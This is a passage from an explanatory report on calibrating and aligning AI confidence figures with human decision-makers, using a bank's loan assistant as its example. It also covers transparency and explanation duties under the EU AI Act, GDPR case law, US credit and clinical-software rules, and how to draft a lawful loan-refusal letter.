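The main measure was how often players' final guess was the more common color in the pile. When their first guess was the less common color, players in the two better-aligned groups switched more often than those in the least-aligned group, by at least 15 percentage points. When their first guess was the more common color, they kept it less often, by 1 or 2 points. Poor calibration can't explain the least-aligned group's results, since its ECE was lower than that of either better-aligned group.

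The theorem doesn't explain much of the difference either. In an appendix to their preprint of the study, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculate the best result a "rational" player could have achieved in each group, and this result hardly differs between groups. A simpler explanation is that the AI in the least-aligned group rarely contradicted a wrong guess. With the pile that was 45% red, a player would see mostly red cards and guess red, and the AI's 54% would also favor red. The researchers found that the AI contradicted wrong guesses more often in the better-aligned groups. The experiment therefore shows that advice helps less when it repeats the person's mistakes, but it supports the theorem only indirectly.

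### Recalibrating within levels of human confidence

Correcting the system's figure separately for each level of the person's confidence fixes this. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez prove that calibration within every level is enough for alignment. In the loan example, the system would replace 70% with 90% when the officer is doubtful and with 65% when the officer is confident. The officer would then make the best decision in both cases by comparing the new figure with 75%.

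For the card game, the researchers divided players' confidence into four levels and applied histogram binning with five bins in each, using the data from the 302 extra participants. A new group then played with the same biased selection of cards and the system's adjusted confidence figures. The maximum alignment error fell from 0.20 to 0.12, but players chose the better color only about 2 percentage points more often, whether their first guess had been right or wrong. The evidence for this gain was very strong when the first guess was right, but when it was wrong, the odds that the adjustment had helped at all were only about 2.6 to 1.

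The researchers suggest that finer bins or more data might have helped more. But after exclusions, they already had about 300 rounds for each of the 20 corrected figures, and they fitted the correction to the true share of red cards in each pile. A bank sees only whether each borrower repaid, which is a much noisier measure. By the researchers' formula, halving the permitted alignment error takes about four times as many cases if the number of bins stays the same.

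### Learning from experience

Alignment may also affect how quickly people learn to use a system. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, May 2026) analyzes regret, the total shortfall compared with someone who knew the best decision rule from the start. If the person's confidence has *H* levels and the system's has *B*, worst-case regret over *T* decisions grows at least as fast as √(*HBT*). With perfect alignment, a simple algorithm keeps regret to about √(*HT* log *T*), which doesn't depend on *B*.

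The difference comes from how much there is to learn. With four levels of human confidence and 13 system figures, there are 52 combinations to learn separately if the system is unaligned. With perfect alignment, each human level has a single cut-off above which acting is right, so there are only four cut-offs to learn.

The researchers ran learning algorithms on the recorded data from the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that searched for cut-offs had less regret than one that treated every combination of human and system confidence separately, except on the income task. The cut-off algorithms worked despite imperfect alignment because they only need good outcomes to become more common as the system's confidence rises within each level of human confidence.

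These tests don't show that people would learn the same way. In the loan example, an algorithm could find the best rule by setting the cut-off at 70% for doubtful officers and 85% for confident ones. A human officer is unlikely to try a higher cut-off for the loans that look better. The analysis also assumes that the learner sees every outcome, but Corvelo Benz and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't true of refused loans.

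### What the repair requires in practice

The bank would have to record the officer's confidence before showing any advice, as in the card game, and store it with the loan's outcome. Two or three confidence levels are enough to start with. The officer's confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, because the repair uses the levels only to sort the loans into groups. But "confident" may mean different things to different officers, and fitting a separate correction for each officer would take far more data.

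Using the system can also change an officer's confidence. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *As Confidence Aligns*, had 270 people predict incomes alone, then with an AI, then alone again. Their confidence in their own answers moved towards the AI's and stayed there without the AI, though less so if they got immediate feedback. Recording an officer's confidence before showing the advice therefore excludes the influence of that advice, but not of advice the officer saw earlier. The bank would have to recheck the correction after officers had used the system for a while.

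Training officers to judge their own confidence better could have the same effect on the correction, but accurate figures from the system may not be the best way to train them. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices estimated the chance that images of blood cells showed cancerous cells, before and after practicing with an AI that was right 94% of the time. Only those who saw the AI's original, overly cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The calibration part of their Brier score fell from 0.063 to about 0.041, mainly because their estimates became less extreme, and they showed no clear advantage in telling the cells apart. Those who saw well-calibrated probabilities or yes-or-no answers did not become better calibrated. A bank could use overly cautious figures on practice files, but on real applications they would misstate the chance of repayment.

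The repaired figure may also be hard to accept, because in the medium band it rises when the officer has doubts. An officer who noticed this could report doubt to get a favored applicant approved. The bank should check whether officers' stated confidence changes after it introduces the repair.

Even a perfect repair may not be worth the effort. Fully reviewing the medium band already earns the bank 21 units, and the repair would raise this to 36. But officers would have to record their confidence on all 1,000 applications, because asking only about the medium band would reveal the system's rating. The 15-unit gain would exceed the cost of this extra work only if each entry cost less than 0.015 units, about a twentieth of the cost of a full review.

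## What the decision-maker must be told about a recommendation

The European Union's AI Act and the main US rules on clinical software mostly call for information about a system's overall performance or the basis of a recommendation. They don't expressly require a calibrated confidence figure. The bank's printed label already goes further. But the AI Act will also require things a label can't provide, including a manual and a real power to override the system.

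### Whether the AI Act covers the loan assistant

The Act's detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, which include systems for the uses listed in its Annex III and certain systems in regulated products such as medical devices. One of the Annex III uses is assessing people's creditworthiness. *Essential Services*, a European Commission web page of examples, includes systems that turn a person's payment behavior and income into a score to support a decision on a consumer loan or mortgage. The loan assistant is therefore high-risk even though an officer makes the final decision. The page excludes tools that only value collateral or monitor existing loans. The category covers natural persons, so a tool used only for lending to companies would presumably be outside it too. The examples are guidance on how to read Annex III, which is binding law.

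The Act divides the duties between a provider, which develops a system or markets it under its own name, and a deployer, which uses it. If the bank buys the loan assistant from a software company, the company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. If the bank builds the assistant itself, it is both. The loan officer is neither, but is the person the bank assigns to oversee the system.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. As of December 2026, they don't yet bind the bank or its supplier. For products such as medical devices, the Commission can limit some of the duties where product law already gives equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

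A system already on the market or in use before the relevant date comes under the high-risk rules only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the bank starts using its loan assistant in 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the duties may never apply. Replacing the model would presumably count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether fitting a new correction to the old model would. A bank that wanted to stay outside the rules would therefore have a reason to delay both, even though the system's confidence figures need regular correction.

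Providers and deployers already have a related duty to take measures to support the "AI literacy" of staff who use AI systems, considering their knowledge, their training and the context of use. The 2026 regulation softened this duty and made explicit that nobody has to guarantee any particular level of literacy. The bank must therefore do something to help its officers understand the loan assistant, but the law doesn't specify that they must learn what "85%" means.

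### What the provider must tell the bank

Article 13 of the Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions for use that state, among other things, the system's purpose, its level of accuracy, the metrics used to measure it, and any foreseeable circumstances that could change it. Article 15 repeats the duty to declare accuracy levels and metrics, and requires the system to perform consistently throughout its life.

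Neither article names a metric. The provider of the bank's raw model could truthfully declare any of these:

| Declared metric | Value for the raw model | What the officer could learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recommendations that were right | 72% | How often borrowers repaid overall |
| Discrimination | 66% | How well the figures rank borrowers |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 11 points | How far off the figures are on average |
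| Share repaid at each confidence value | 85%, 70%, 60%, 50% | What each figure means |

Only the last row would let the officer see that approving the loans marked 85% loses money.

The Act can reasonably be read to require something like the last row whenever a system displays a probability. Article 13 requires instructions to include, "where applicable", information that enables deployers to interpret the output, and a displayed probability is part of the output. It is also hard to argue that calibration is irrelevant to a probability's accuracy. But a provider could reply that the legislators specifically asked for other information and didn't ask for this. It could also state in the manual that the percentages are scores, not frequencies. No court has settled the question because the duty doesn't apply yet.

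The accuracy a provider declares must be a level "which can be expected". This wording favors accuracy measured on held-out cases, since accuracy measured on the cases used to fit the model is too high. Recital 74, in the Act's preamble, also refers to the *expected* level of performance, though recitals only help interpret the articles and impose no duties of their own.

The instructions must also cover performance for specific groups "when appropriate". Self-employed borrowers in the bank's high band repay at a rate below the break-even probability, so omitting that rate hardly seems appropriate.

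The requirement on explanations is weaker than many readers would expect. The provider must describe the system's capabilities "to provide information that is relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable". Nothing on this list obliges the provider to build a system that gives reasons for each recommendation. (An affected person may have a separate right to an explanation, which would give the bank its own reason to want one.)

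### What the officer must be able to do

Article 14 concerns the people who oversee the system. The provider must design and supply it so that they can, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
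- intervene in its operation or stop it

Much of this applies to each recommendation as well as to the system. To interpret an output correctly, an officer needs to know what the figure means for the particular application, and the power to override applies to one decision at a time.

The Act's duty on over-reliance applies especially to systems that give people recommendations, but it only requires enabling people to be aware of the risk. In the city-photo experiment described earlier, warning people about an overconfident AI didn't improve their decisions, because they also rejected more of its right answers. The Act doesn't mention the error of rejecting right answers, which costs the bank money whenever it leads an officer to refuse a profitable loan.

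The need for correct interpretation is a stronger argument for calibrated figures. Few people in that experiment noticed the overconfidence on their own, so a provider that shows raw figures can hardly assume that officers will correct them. A table in the manual that converts 85% to 70% might satisfy the letter of the article, but correcting the figure on the screen would be simpler and leave less room for mistakes.

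Article 26 gives the bank its own duties as deployer. It must use the system according to the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An officer who needed a director's signature to override a recommendation would not have much authority. To the extent that the bank controls the input data, it must also ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose.

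The bank must also monitor the system. Under the Act, a financial institution that follows the internal governance rules in EU financial services law counts as having fulfilled this duty, so whether the bank has to check repayment rates in each band depends largely on those rules. Following them does not fulfil the separate duty to assign competent overseers.

### The standards that should fill in the details

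The Act leaves many details to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Following them is voluntary, but once the EU has published a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that a system that follows it meets the requirements the standard covers. This is called a presumption of conformity.

Most of these standards don't exist yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and a later one in August 2025. The delay was one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. One harmonised standard, on quality management for providers, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

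The European Commission has asked for standards on subjects including transparency, human oversight and accuracy. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, lists drafts on logging, transparency and human oversight as three parts of one "trustworthiness framework". The logging draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went to the national standards bodies for comment in May 2026. The oversight draft is not specific to any sector, according to its catalog entry from Serbia's standards body, ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229-3:2026* (2026), so it may not help lenders much in choosing a metric for repayment probabilities.

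In November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the work on these standards more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). For now, a provider has to choose and justify its own accuracy metrics, and it would be sensible to include calibration even if no standard requires it yet.

### The US test for clinical software

US law approaches the question from the other side. It doesn't impose a general duty to explain recommendations to doctors, but it offers developers an exemption if doctors can check them. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, as amended by the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, exempts software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

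- it doesn't analyze medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or similar patterns
- it displays or analyzes medical information
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional
- it enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of the recommendations, so that the developer doesn't intend the professional to rely primarily on them

The mammography programs described earlier fail the first condition, however good their explanations are. A program that recommends a drug based on a patient's records and shows the guideline it applied could meet all four conditions.

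Under the last condition, the doctor must be able to see why the software suggested this drug for this patient. An overall accuracy figure wouldn't be enough, and the statute doesn't require one or a confidence figure. The condition depends on what the developer intends, so a program could qualify even if busy doctors usually accepted its advice without checking.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains its reading in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, nonbinding guidance that it revised in January 2026. The guidance recommends telling doctors which patients the software is for, what data it needs, and how well it did in validation studies, and explaining its logic in plain language. It also recommends pointing out relevant unknowns for the particular patient, such as missing data. The FDA doubts that a doctor making an urgent decision has time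 for an independent review, so software for emergencies is unlikely to qualify.

The FDA's approach has at times discouraged numerical confidence. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA considered a risk score for a specific disease to fall outside the exemption, so a developer could have brought its software under device regulation by adding "85% chance of malignancy". The 2026 version is less strict about specific outputs. The FDA now doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation where only one option is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other conditions.

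### Disclosures in health records software

A separate 2024 US rule is closer to the AI Act's requirement for a manual. It covers developers of electronic health record software certified by the US health department. Certification is voluntary, but Medicare's payment rules give hospitals a strong reason to use certified products. From January 2025, these developers had to give users a set of facts about the predictive tools they supply with the software.

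The 31 facts include the tool's purpose, the patients it is meant for, uses to avoid, how representative the training data were, and how often the developer updates and rechecks the tool. They also include measures of validity and fairness, on data like the training data and on outside data. The developer chooses the measures, so it could report discrimination without calibration. Discrimination alone would not reveal that a model overestimates everyone's risk. The facts describe the tool as a whole, so a doctor can't use them to find out why it flagged a particular patient.

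In December 2025 the department proposed removing these disclosures from the certification requirements as part of wider deregulation. A hospital that relies on them should check whether the removal is final, and would be safer asking for the same facts in its purchase contracts.

### Knowledge limits

The NIST report by Phillips and colleagues sets out four voluntary principles. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs, the intended audience should be able to understand the explanation, and the explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached the output. The fourth principle, knowledge limits, is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and only when it has sufficient confidence in its output.

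The report illustrates the fourth principle with a system that identifies birds. If someone submits a picture of an apple, the system should respond that it can't find a bird. If the picture shows a bird but is too blurry, the system should respond that it can't identify the species. For the loan assistant, the first case corresponds to an applicant of a kind missing from the calibration set, and the second to an application that lacks an essential figure.

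This principle comes closest to requiring calibration, because a threshold for "sufficient confidence" is of little use if the confidence figures are inflated. But it doesn't set a threshold or a method for measuring confidence, so a designer could claim to follow it with uncorrected figures.

The table compares these sources of duties and advice.

| Source | Who informs whom | About what | Figure required | Legal status |
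|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 and Article 15 | Provider informs deployer | The system | Accuracy, with its metrics | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider equips the overseer | The system and each output | None named | Same dates |
| US clinical software exemption | Developer informs the clinician, in return for exemption | Each recommendation | None | Binding statute, with non-binding FDA guidance |
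| US health records rule | Developer informs users | The predictive tool | Validity and fairness, by measures the developer chooses | Condition of certification from 2025, with removal proposed |
| NIST principles | Designer informs users | The system and each output | "Sufficient confidence", with no method | Voluntary |

### The loan assistant's manual

The next table lists the main subjects that Article 13 requires the manual to cover, with suitable entries for the loan assistant. The Act does not prescribe the entries, and its wording does not clearly require the repayment rate for each band.

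| Required subject | Entry for the loan assistant |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Recommendations on personal loans of one size. Not for mortgages or loans to companies. |
| Accuracy and its metrics | Borrowers repaid 85% of past loans in the high band, 70% in the medium band and 57% in the low band. Discrimination is 66%. |
| What could change the accuracy | The figures come only from loans that the bank granted. Job losses or new kinds of applicant could make them too high. |
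| Performance for groups, when appropriate | In the high band, 96% of salaried borrowers repaid and 74% of self-employed borrowers did. |
| How to interpret the output | The printed definitions of each band and of "no recommendation". |
| Oversight measures | Officers may depart from any recommendation. Medium-band and self-employed applicants get a full review. |
| Changes planned in advance | Refitting the correction once a year on newer loans. |
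| Maintenance | Comparing each band's repayment rate with the stated rate as outcomes come in. |
| Logs, where relevant | How to retrieve the figure, band and model version for each application. |

A real manual should give rates from held-out loans, with the number of loans used to calculate each rate. The bank must also keep the logs for at least six months, the Act's general minimum. To compare each recommendation with its outcome, the bank would need to keep them for at least the three years of a loan.

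### The loan assistant's screen

An officer with forty files to get through won't open the manual for each one, so the screen has to carry whatever affects the decision at hand. For an application in the medium band, it could show this:

> This applicant has an estimated 70% chance of repaying in full, which is rated medium confidence. Borrowers repaid 210 of 300 past loans in this band. A full review is recommended because approving without one loses money on average when the chance is below 75%. The main reasons for the estimate are a steady salary, which raised it, and existing debts, which lowered it. It does not take into account the employer's prospects or anything the applicant told you in person. You may approve or refuse against this recommendation. The estimate comes from model version 3, last checked in November 2026.

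The AI Act doesn't prescribe any of these lines. The top line helps meet the duty to make the output interpretable, and the permission to disagree helps meet the duty to let officers override it. The reasons and the list of things not considered have a weaker legal basis, but an officer needs them to notice that the employer is about to close. The FDA recommends similar information for clinical software, and the bank would be following that advice by choice. The reasons are useful only if they actually affected the estimate.

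The bank also has to make it practical for officers to disagree with a recommendation. If accepting one takes a click and overriding it takes a page of justification, officers with little time will mostly accept. Requiring a short note for either choice would be fairer, and would give the bank a record of information officers had that wasn't available to the model.

To keep officers aware of over-reliance, the bank could replace a general warning with a fact from its own records, for example that 60 of the 400 borrowers in the high band defaulted. It should also show that the band as a whole made a profit. The practice on past files suggested earlier would probably work better than a permanent on-screen notice, which officers are likely to stop reading. It would also count towards the literacy duty that already applies.

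When the screen shows "no recommendation", it should give the reason, such as a missing income figure. It should leave out both the percentage and the band, because an officer who saw "70%" would probably still use it. The AI Act has no explicit rule on declining to recommend, so the bank would be following the NIST principle voluntarily.

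## What the person affected by the decision must be told

What a bank must tell a refused credit applicant can depend on whether a model made the decision or only advised the officer who did. In the European Union, the strongest right to an explanation applies only to automated decisions, though the EU's top court has made it harder to call a score mere advice. In the United States, a lender must give reasons for refusing credit whether a person or a model decided.

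### When advice counts as a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on someone or affect them in a similarly serious way. The law's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the result, and demand that a human step in.

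In guidelines adopted in 2018, European data protection authorities rejected the literal reading of "solely", which would let a company escape the rule by having an employee click "confirm". They wrote that the human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and must come from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and who considers all the relevant data.

The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA (C-634/21). A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied a negative assessment. When she asked SCHUFA about the data behind it, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied a score and that the lender made the decision.

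The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. One of its reasons was that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from the agency, which would have no duty to give one, or from the lender, which usually doesn't know how the agency calculated the score.

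The Court set no percentage threshold for "draws strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases, so a pattern like that is enough. The ruling concerned a score that one company passed to another. A bank that builds its own model holds the information itself, so the gap in protection is smaller, and its lawyers could argue that it only has to pass the older test of meaningful human involvement.

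The bank can check how much its officers depend on the label by comparing their judgments with and without it. In the earlier example, officers who had not yet seen the system's figure felt confident about 50 of the 300 low-band loans. If they now see the label and approve only three of 300 new low-band applications, the label is probably the main reason for the difference. The 297 refusals alone would prove little, since the officers might have refused the same people without the label.

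Approving more low-band loans to look independent would be a poor solution, because approving those 50 would have lost the bank 22 units. When officers follow a well-calibrated figure and a cost-based cut-off more closely, the bank earns more, but its claim that the figure is only advice becomes weaker.

Fully reviewing every low-band application would make the human involvement genuine but lose 35 units. The bank could instead accept that these refusals are automated decisions and review those that people contest. If people contested one in ten, and those cases were typical of the band, the reviews would lose about 3.5 units. The bank would still need one of the three legal grounds. "Necessary for a contract" is an uncertain one, because regulators interpret it narrowly and a bank whose officers could read every file will struggle to show that automation is necessary.

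### What "meaningful information" must contain

If Article 22 applies, Article 15 lets the applicant ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and likely consequences of the processing. The company normally has a month to answer. Article 15 requires this information "at least in those cases", so outside them the applicant can get a copy of their data but has no clear right to the logic. A clear right to the logic therefore depends on whether the label counts as advice.

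The Court of Justice explained the GDPR phrase "meaningful information about the logic involved" in February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of the agency's automated credit assessment. The Court ruled that the agency had to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to that person's data to reach that result.

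Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The bank could give an applicant the correct formula for its Platt correction without helping them understand the decision. The statement "we consider income, debts and employment" is easy to understand, but it is true of every applicant and doesn't explain any one refusal. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. For example, the bank could state how much lower the applicant's debts would have had to be.

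The Court also held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied access to information if disclosing it would endanger a business secret. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the two sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. A bank that buys its model should therefore make sure its contract obliges the supplier to provide this information, since a secrecy clause in the software license won't determine what the person may see.

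Neither ruling requires the lender to tell applicants how often estimates like theirs are right, so an applicant could receive a clear explanation of how the lender reached an estimate without learning that it is overconfident.

These rules may change because the European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025. The 2026 law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules did not change the GDPR. One proposed amendment would allow a company to rely on contractual necessity even if a person could have made the decision instead. Liberties, a campaign group, objects that another would make it harder for people to access their data. In *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the consultancy usd expects agreement on the rest of the package in the first half of 2027.

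### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act covers many decisions that the GDPR's rules on automated decisions don't reach, because it applies even when a person makes the decision. The text on the European Commission's help site, AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, sets these conditions:

- the deployer, here the bank, made the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III
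- the decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly serious way
- the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights

The last condition depends on the applicant's own view, so the bank can't insist on proof of harm before it answers. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's association, notes in *New application dates high risk AI system rules* that the creditworthiness category in Annex III excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. Someone refused because a fraud filter flagged their application might therefore have no claim under Article 86. The right also doesn't cover systems for managing critical infrastructure.

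The person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". For the loan assistant, an explanation of the system's role would cover the estimate, the recommendation, and what the officer did with them. The main elements can include facts that the model never used. If an officer refuses an applicant in the high band because the applicant's employer is about to close, the closure is the main element. An explanation of the model's logic would not account for the refusal, since the model's output favored approval.

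Article 86 applies only to the extent that other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. For personal loans, the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive provides much of it. The directive, which member states were to apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers ask for an explanation whenever a lender's creditworthiness check involves automated processing of personal data. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the processing and its effect on the decision. Consumers can also give their own view and ask for a review. These rights apply even if the decision isn't fully automated, so for a bank making ordinary consumer loans, the directive may matter more than Article 86.

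People often need an explanation of a decision before they can claim compensation or go to court, according to the Austrian social affairs ministry's *Enlightenment 4.0 Business manual* (2025).

### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The amended Act doesn't make clear when Article 86 applies. Under Article 113, most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed only Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which will apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amendments don't mention it.

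On one reading, therefore, the right already exists. The German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte stresses in *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) that the amendments postponed specific obligations and left the general date unchanged. The stated reasons for the delay also have little to do with Article 86. Recital 40 of the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, cites missing standards and the late appointment of national authorities, but a bank can tell an applicant why it refused a loan without waiting for either.

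The other reading is that Article 86 is in force but has nothing to apply to. It covers only "high-risk" systems, and Article 6, which makes the systems in Annex III high-risk, is in one of the postponed sections. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the delay includes the classification rules. Article 6 also exempts some systems in Annex III that pose no significant risk, so until it applies, nobody can tell exactly which systems on the list are high-risk.

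The Council of the European Union recognized the problem in a paper on the 2025 proposal, but its answer can support either side. It stated that no system counts as high-risk while Article 6 doesn't apply, but also that duties outside the postponed sections, such as Article 86, "may already apply". A similar problem affects the duty to register high-risk systems. *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2026), a news report, points out that the amendments didn't move the article containing that duty either.

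The exemption for systems already in use is another obstacle for applicants, because the wording of Article 111 exempts them from "this Regulation" and not just from the high-risk rules. Read literally, this suspends Article 86 for every loan model now in use, since no change made before December 2027 can end the exemption. But the same reading would also suspend the duty to support staff's AI literacy, which has applied since 2025, and it is hard to believe lawmakers intended that.

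The second reading seems somewhat stronger, because Article 86 uses a legal category that doesn't take effect until December 2027. The bank would still be unwise to refuse applicants an explanation on this ground, because credit law and the GDPR may already entitle them to most of the same information, and a court could adopt the first reading.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

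The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, give an applicant who is refused credit the right to know the specific principal reasons. The lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application, and either give the reasons then or tell the applicant how to request them. The duty is the same whether an officer, a model or both made the decision.

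Under Regulation B, it is not specific enough to tell applicants that they didn't meet the lender's internal standards or that they didn't reach a qualifying score. "Your application was rated low confidence" is a version of the second statement, so it isn't specific enough either.

The official commentary on Regulation B specifies where the reasons for a refusal must come from. If a scoring system led to the refusal, the reasons must be factors that the system scored. If the applicant passed the scoring stage and an officer then refused, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. If the score fell into a "gray band" and the lender refused after a manual assessment, the reasons must come from both. The last case matches the bank's medium band, so after a full review the officer must record their own reasons along with those from the model to make an accurate letter possible.

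The American duty is lighter than the European one in that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of employment" can be enough. But the lender must name the real factor, even if the applicant would find it puzzling. The commentary also advises that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help. If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires further disclosures, including the credit score it used and the agency that supplied the report.

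The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes Regulation B, issued two circulars on how these rules apply to AI. In 2022 it said that a lender can't justify vague reasons by saying its model is too complex to understand. In 2023 it added that lenders can't just pick the closest item from the bureau's sample list of reasons. For example, if a model scored an applicant lower because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an adequate reason.

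Lenders' duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, and it applies to AI models with or without these circulars. The circulars never had the force of law and are a poor basis for compliance. In May 2025 the bureau, under new leadership, withdrew 67 guidance documents, so anyone citing an older statement needs to check whether it is still in effect.

### State rules on automated decisions

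Several states have added rights, though banks are often exempt. California's privacy regulations on automated decisions cover lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses must notify people before using automated decision-making technology and, on request, explain its logic and the outcome. Those already using it must comply by 1 January 2027. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. To stay outside them, a business needs a person who knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. This resembles the European test of meaningful involvement. California's privacy law exempts personal data covered by the federal financial privacy law, which would include much of what a bank holds about a loan applicant.

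Minnesota's privacy law, in force since July 2025, lets people question the result of automated profiling that led to a serious decision about them. They can learn why they got that result and what they could have done to get a different one. The law thus requires something the Court of Justice only suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. But it exempts banks altogether, so it is more relevant to landlords, for example.

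Colorado passed a broader law in 2024. In its original form, it required companies to tell people the principal reasons for an adverse decision and how much the AI system had contributed to it, and to let them correct wrong data and appeal. Legislators later postponed the law's effective date from February to June 2026, so a lender should check its current text and date.

### Why a confidence band is not a reason

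Suppose two applicants each have a corrected 60% chance of repaying, which puts them in the low band. One has heavy debts, and the other has been in work for only a few months. The first could improve their chances by paying off a loan and the second by staying in work longer, but neither could learn this if both were told only "low confidence".

The band summarizes the model's assessment of the applicant's circumstances, so giving it as the reason amounts to telling the applicant that the bank refused because its model recommended refusing. The band can also change when the applicant's circumstances have not. When the bank corrected its figures, applicants with a raw score of 0.85 dropped into the medium band, although their salaries and debts were the same.

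Like officers, a refused applicant could also misread "low confidence" to mean that the bank is unsure of its assessment or expects a default.

The band and the percentage belong in an explanation of the system's role, where they help the applicant understand how the facts led to a refusal, but they can't replace those facts.

### A refusal that fails and one that works

In this invented example, an applicant in the low band gets the following letter:

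> We are sorry that we cannot offer you a loan. Our AI system gave your application a "low confidence" rating, which does not meet our lending standards. The system is advisory only, and a member of staff made the final decision. We cannot give further details because the system is commercially confidential.

Every sentence in the letter could be true, except perhaps the last. But it gives the rating and the bank's own standards as its reasons, the two kinds of statement that Regulation B rejects. The applicant can't tell from "advisory only" what the system recommended or whether the member of staff considered anything else. The claim of confidentiality leaves out the weighing of interests that the Court of Justice requires when the GDPR right applies. The applicant also can't check whether the bank had the right facts.

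A better letter would be:

> We have refused your loan application. The main reasons are that repayments on your existing debts take €900 of your €2,000 monthly income, and that you have been in your job for only four months. A computer model used your income, debts and employment history to estimate a 60% chance that you would repay in full. It recommends refusal when the estimate is below 65%. A loan officer read your application, found nothing that outweighed the estimate, and decided to refuse. The officer was free to decide otherwise. If your debt repayments had been €500 a month or less and everything else had been the same, the estimate would have been 70%. We would then have done a full review, which might or might not have led to a loan. We took your income and employment details from your payslips, and your debts from the enclosed credit agency report. If anything is wrong or missing,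 you can reply to this letter and a different officer will review your application. You can also ask for a copy of your data or complain to the data protection authority.

Each part has a job to do under the rules described above.

| Part of the letter | What it helps the bank satisfy |
|---|---|
| Debts and time in the job | Regulation B's principal reasons, and the "main elements" in Article 86 |
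| The estimate, the 65% limit and the officer's part | The system's role, under Article 86 |
| The €500 example | "Meaningful information" under the GDPR |
| Data sources and a second review | The rights to check the data, give a view and contest the decision |

An American version of the letter would also need the standard notice about credit discrimination, the name of the lender's regulator, and the credit report disclosures. In the European Union, a refusal that counts as an automated decision needs a legal ground, and a letter cannot substitute for one.

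The letter also has to be true. If the officer spent ten seconds on the file, the bank can't write that the officer read the application and found nothing to outweigh the estimate. The bank can give the debts and the short time in the job as reasons only if they lowered the estimate, which it has to establish by testing its explanations.

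## Choosing an explanation and testing it

The bank needs a method for finding reasons like the two in the refusal letter, and the best method depends on who will read them. It then has to test both whether the reasons accurately describe how the model reached its recommendation and whether officers decide better when they see them, because an explanation can pass one test and fail the other.

### Five kinds of explanation

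| Explanation | Question it answers | Reader it suits | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each input | How much did each fact raise or lower the estimate? | Developer, auditor, or an officer with the file open | The reader takes a contribution for advice on what to change |
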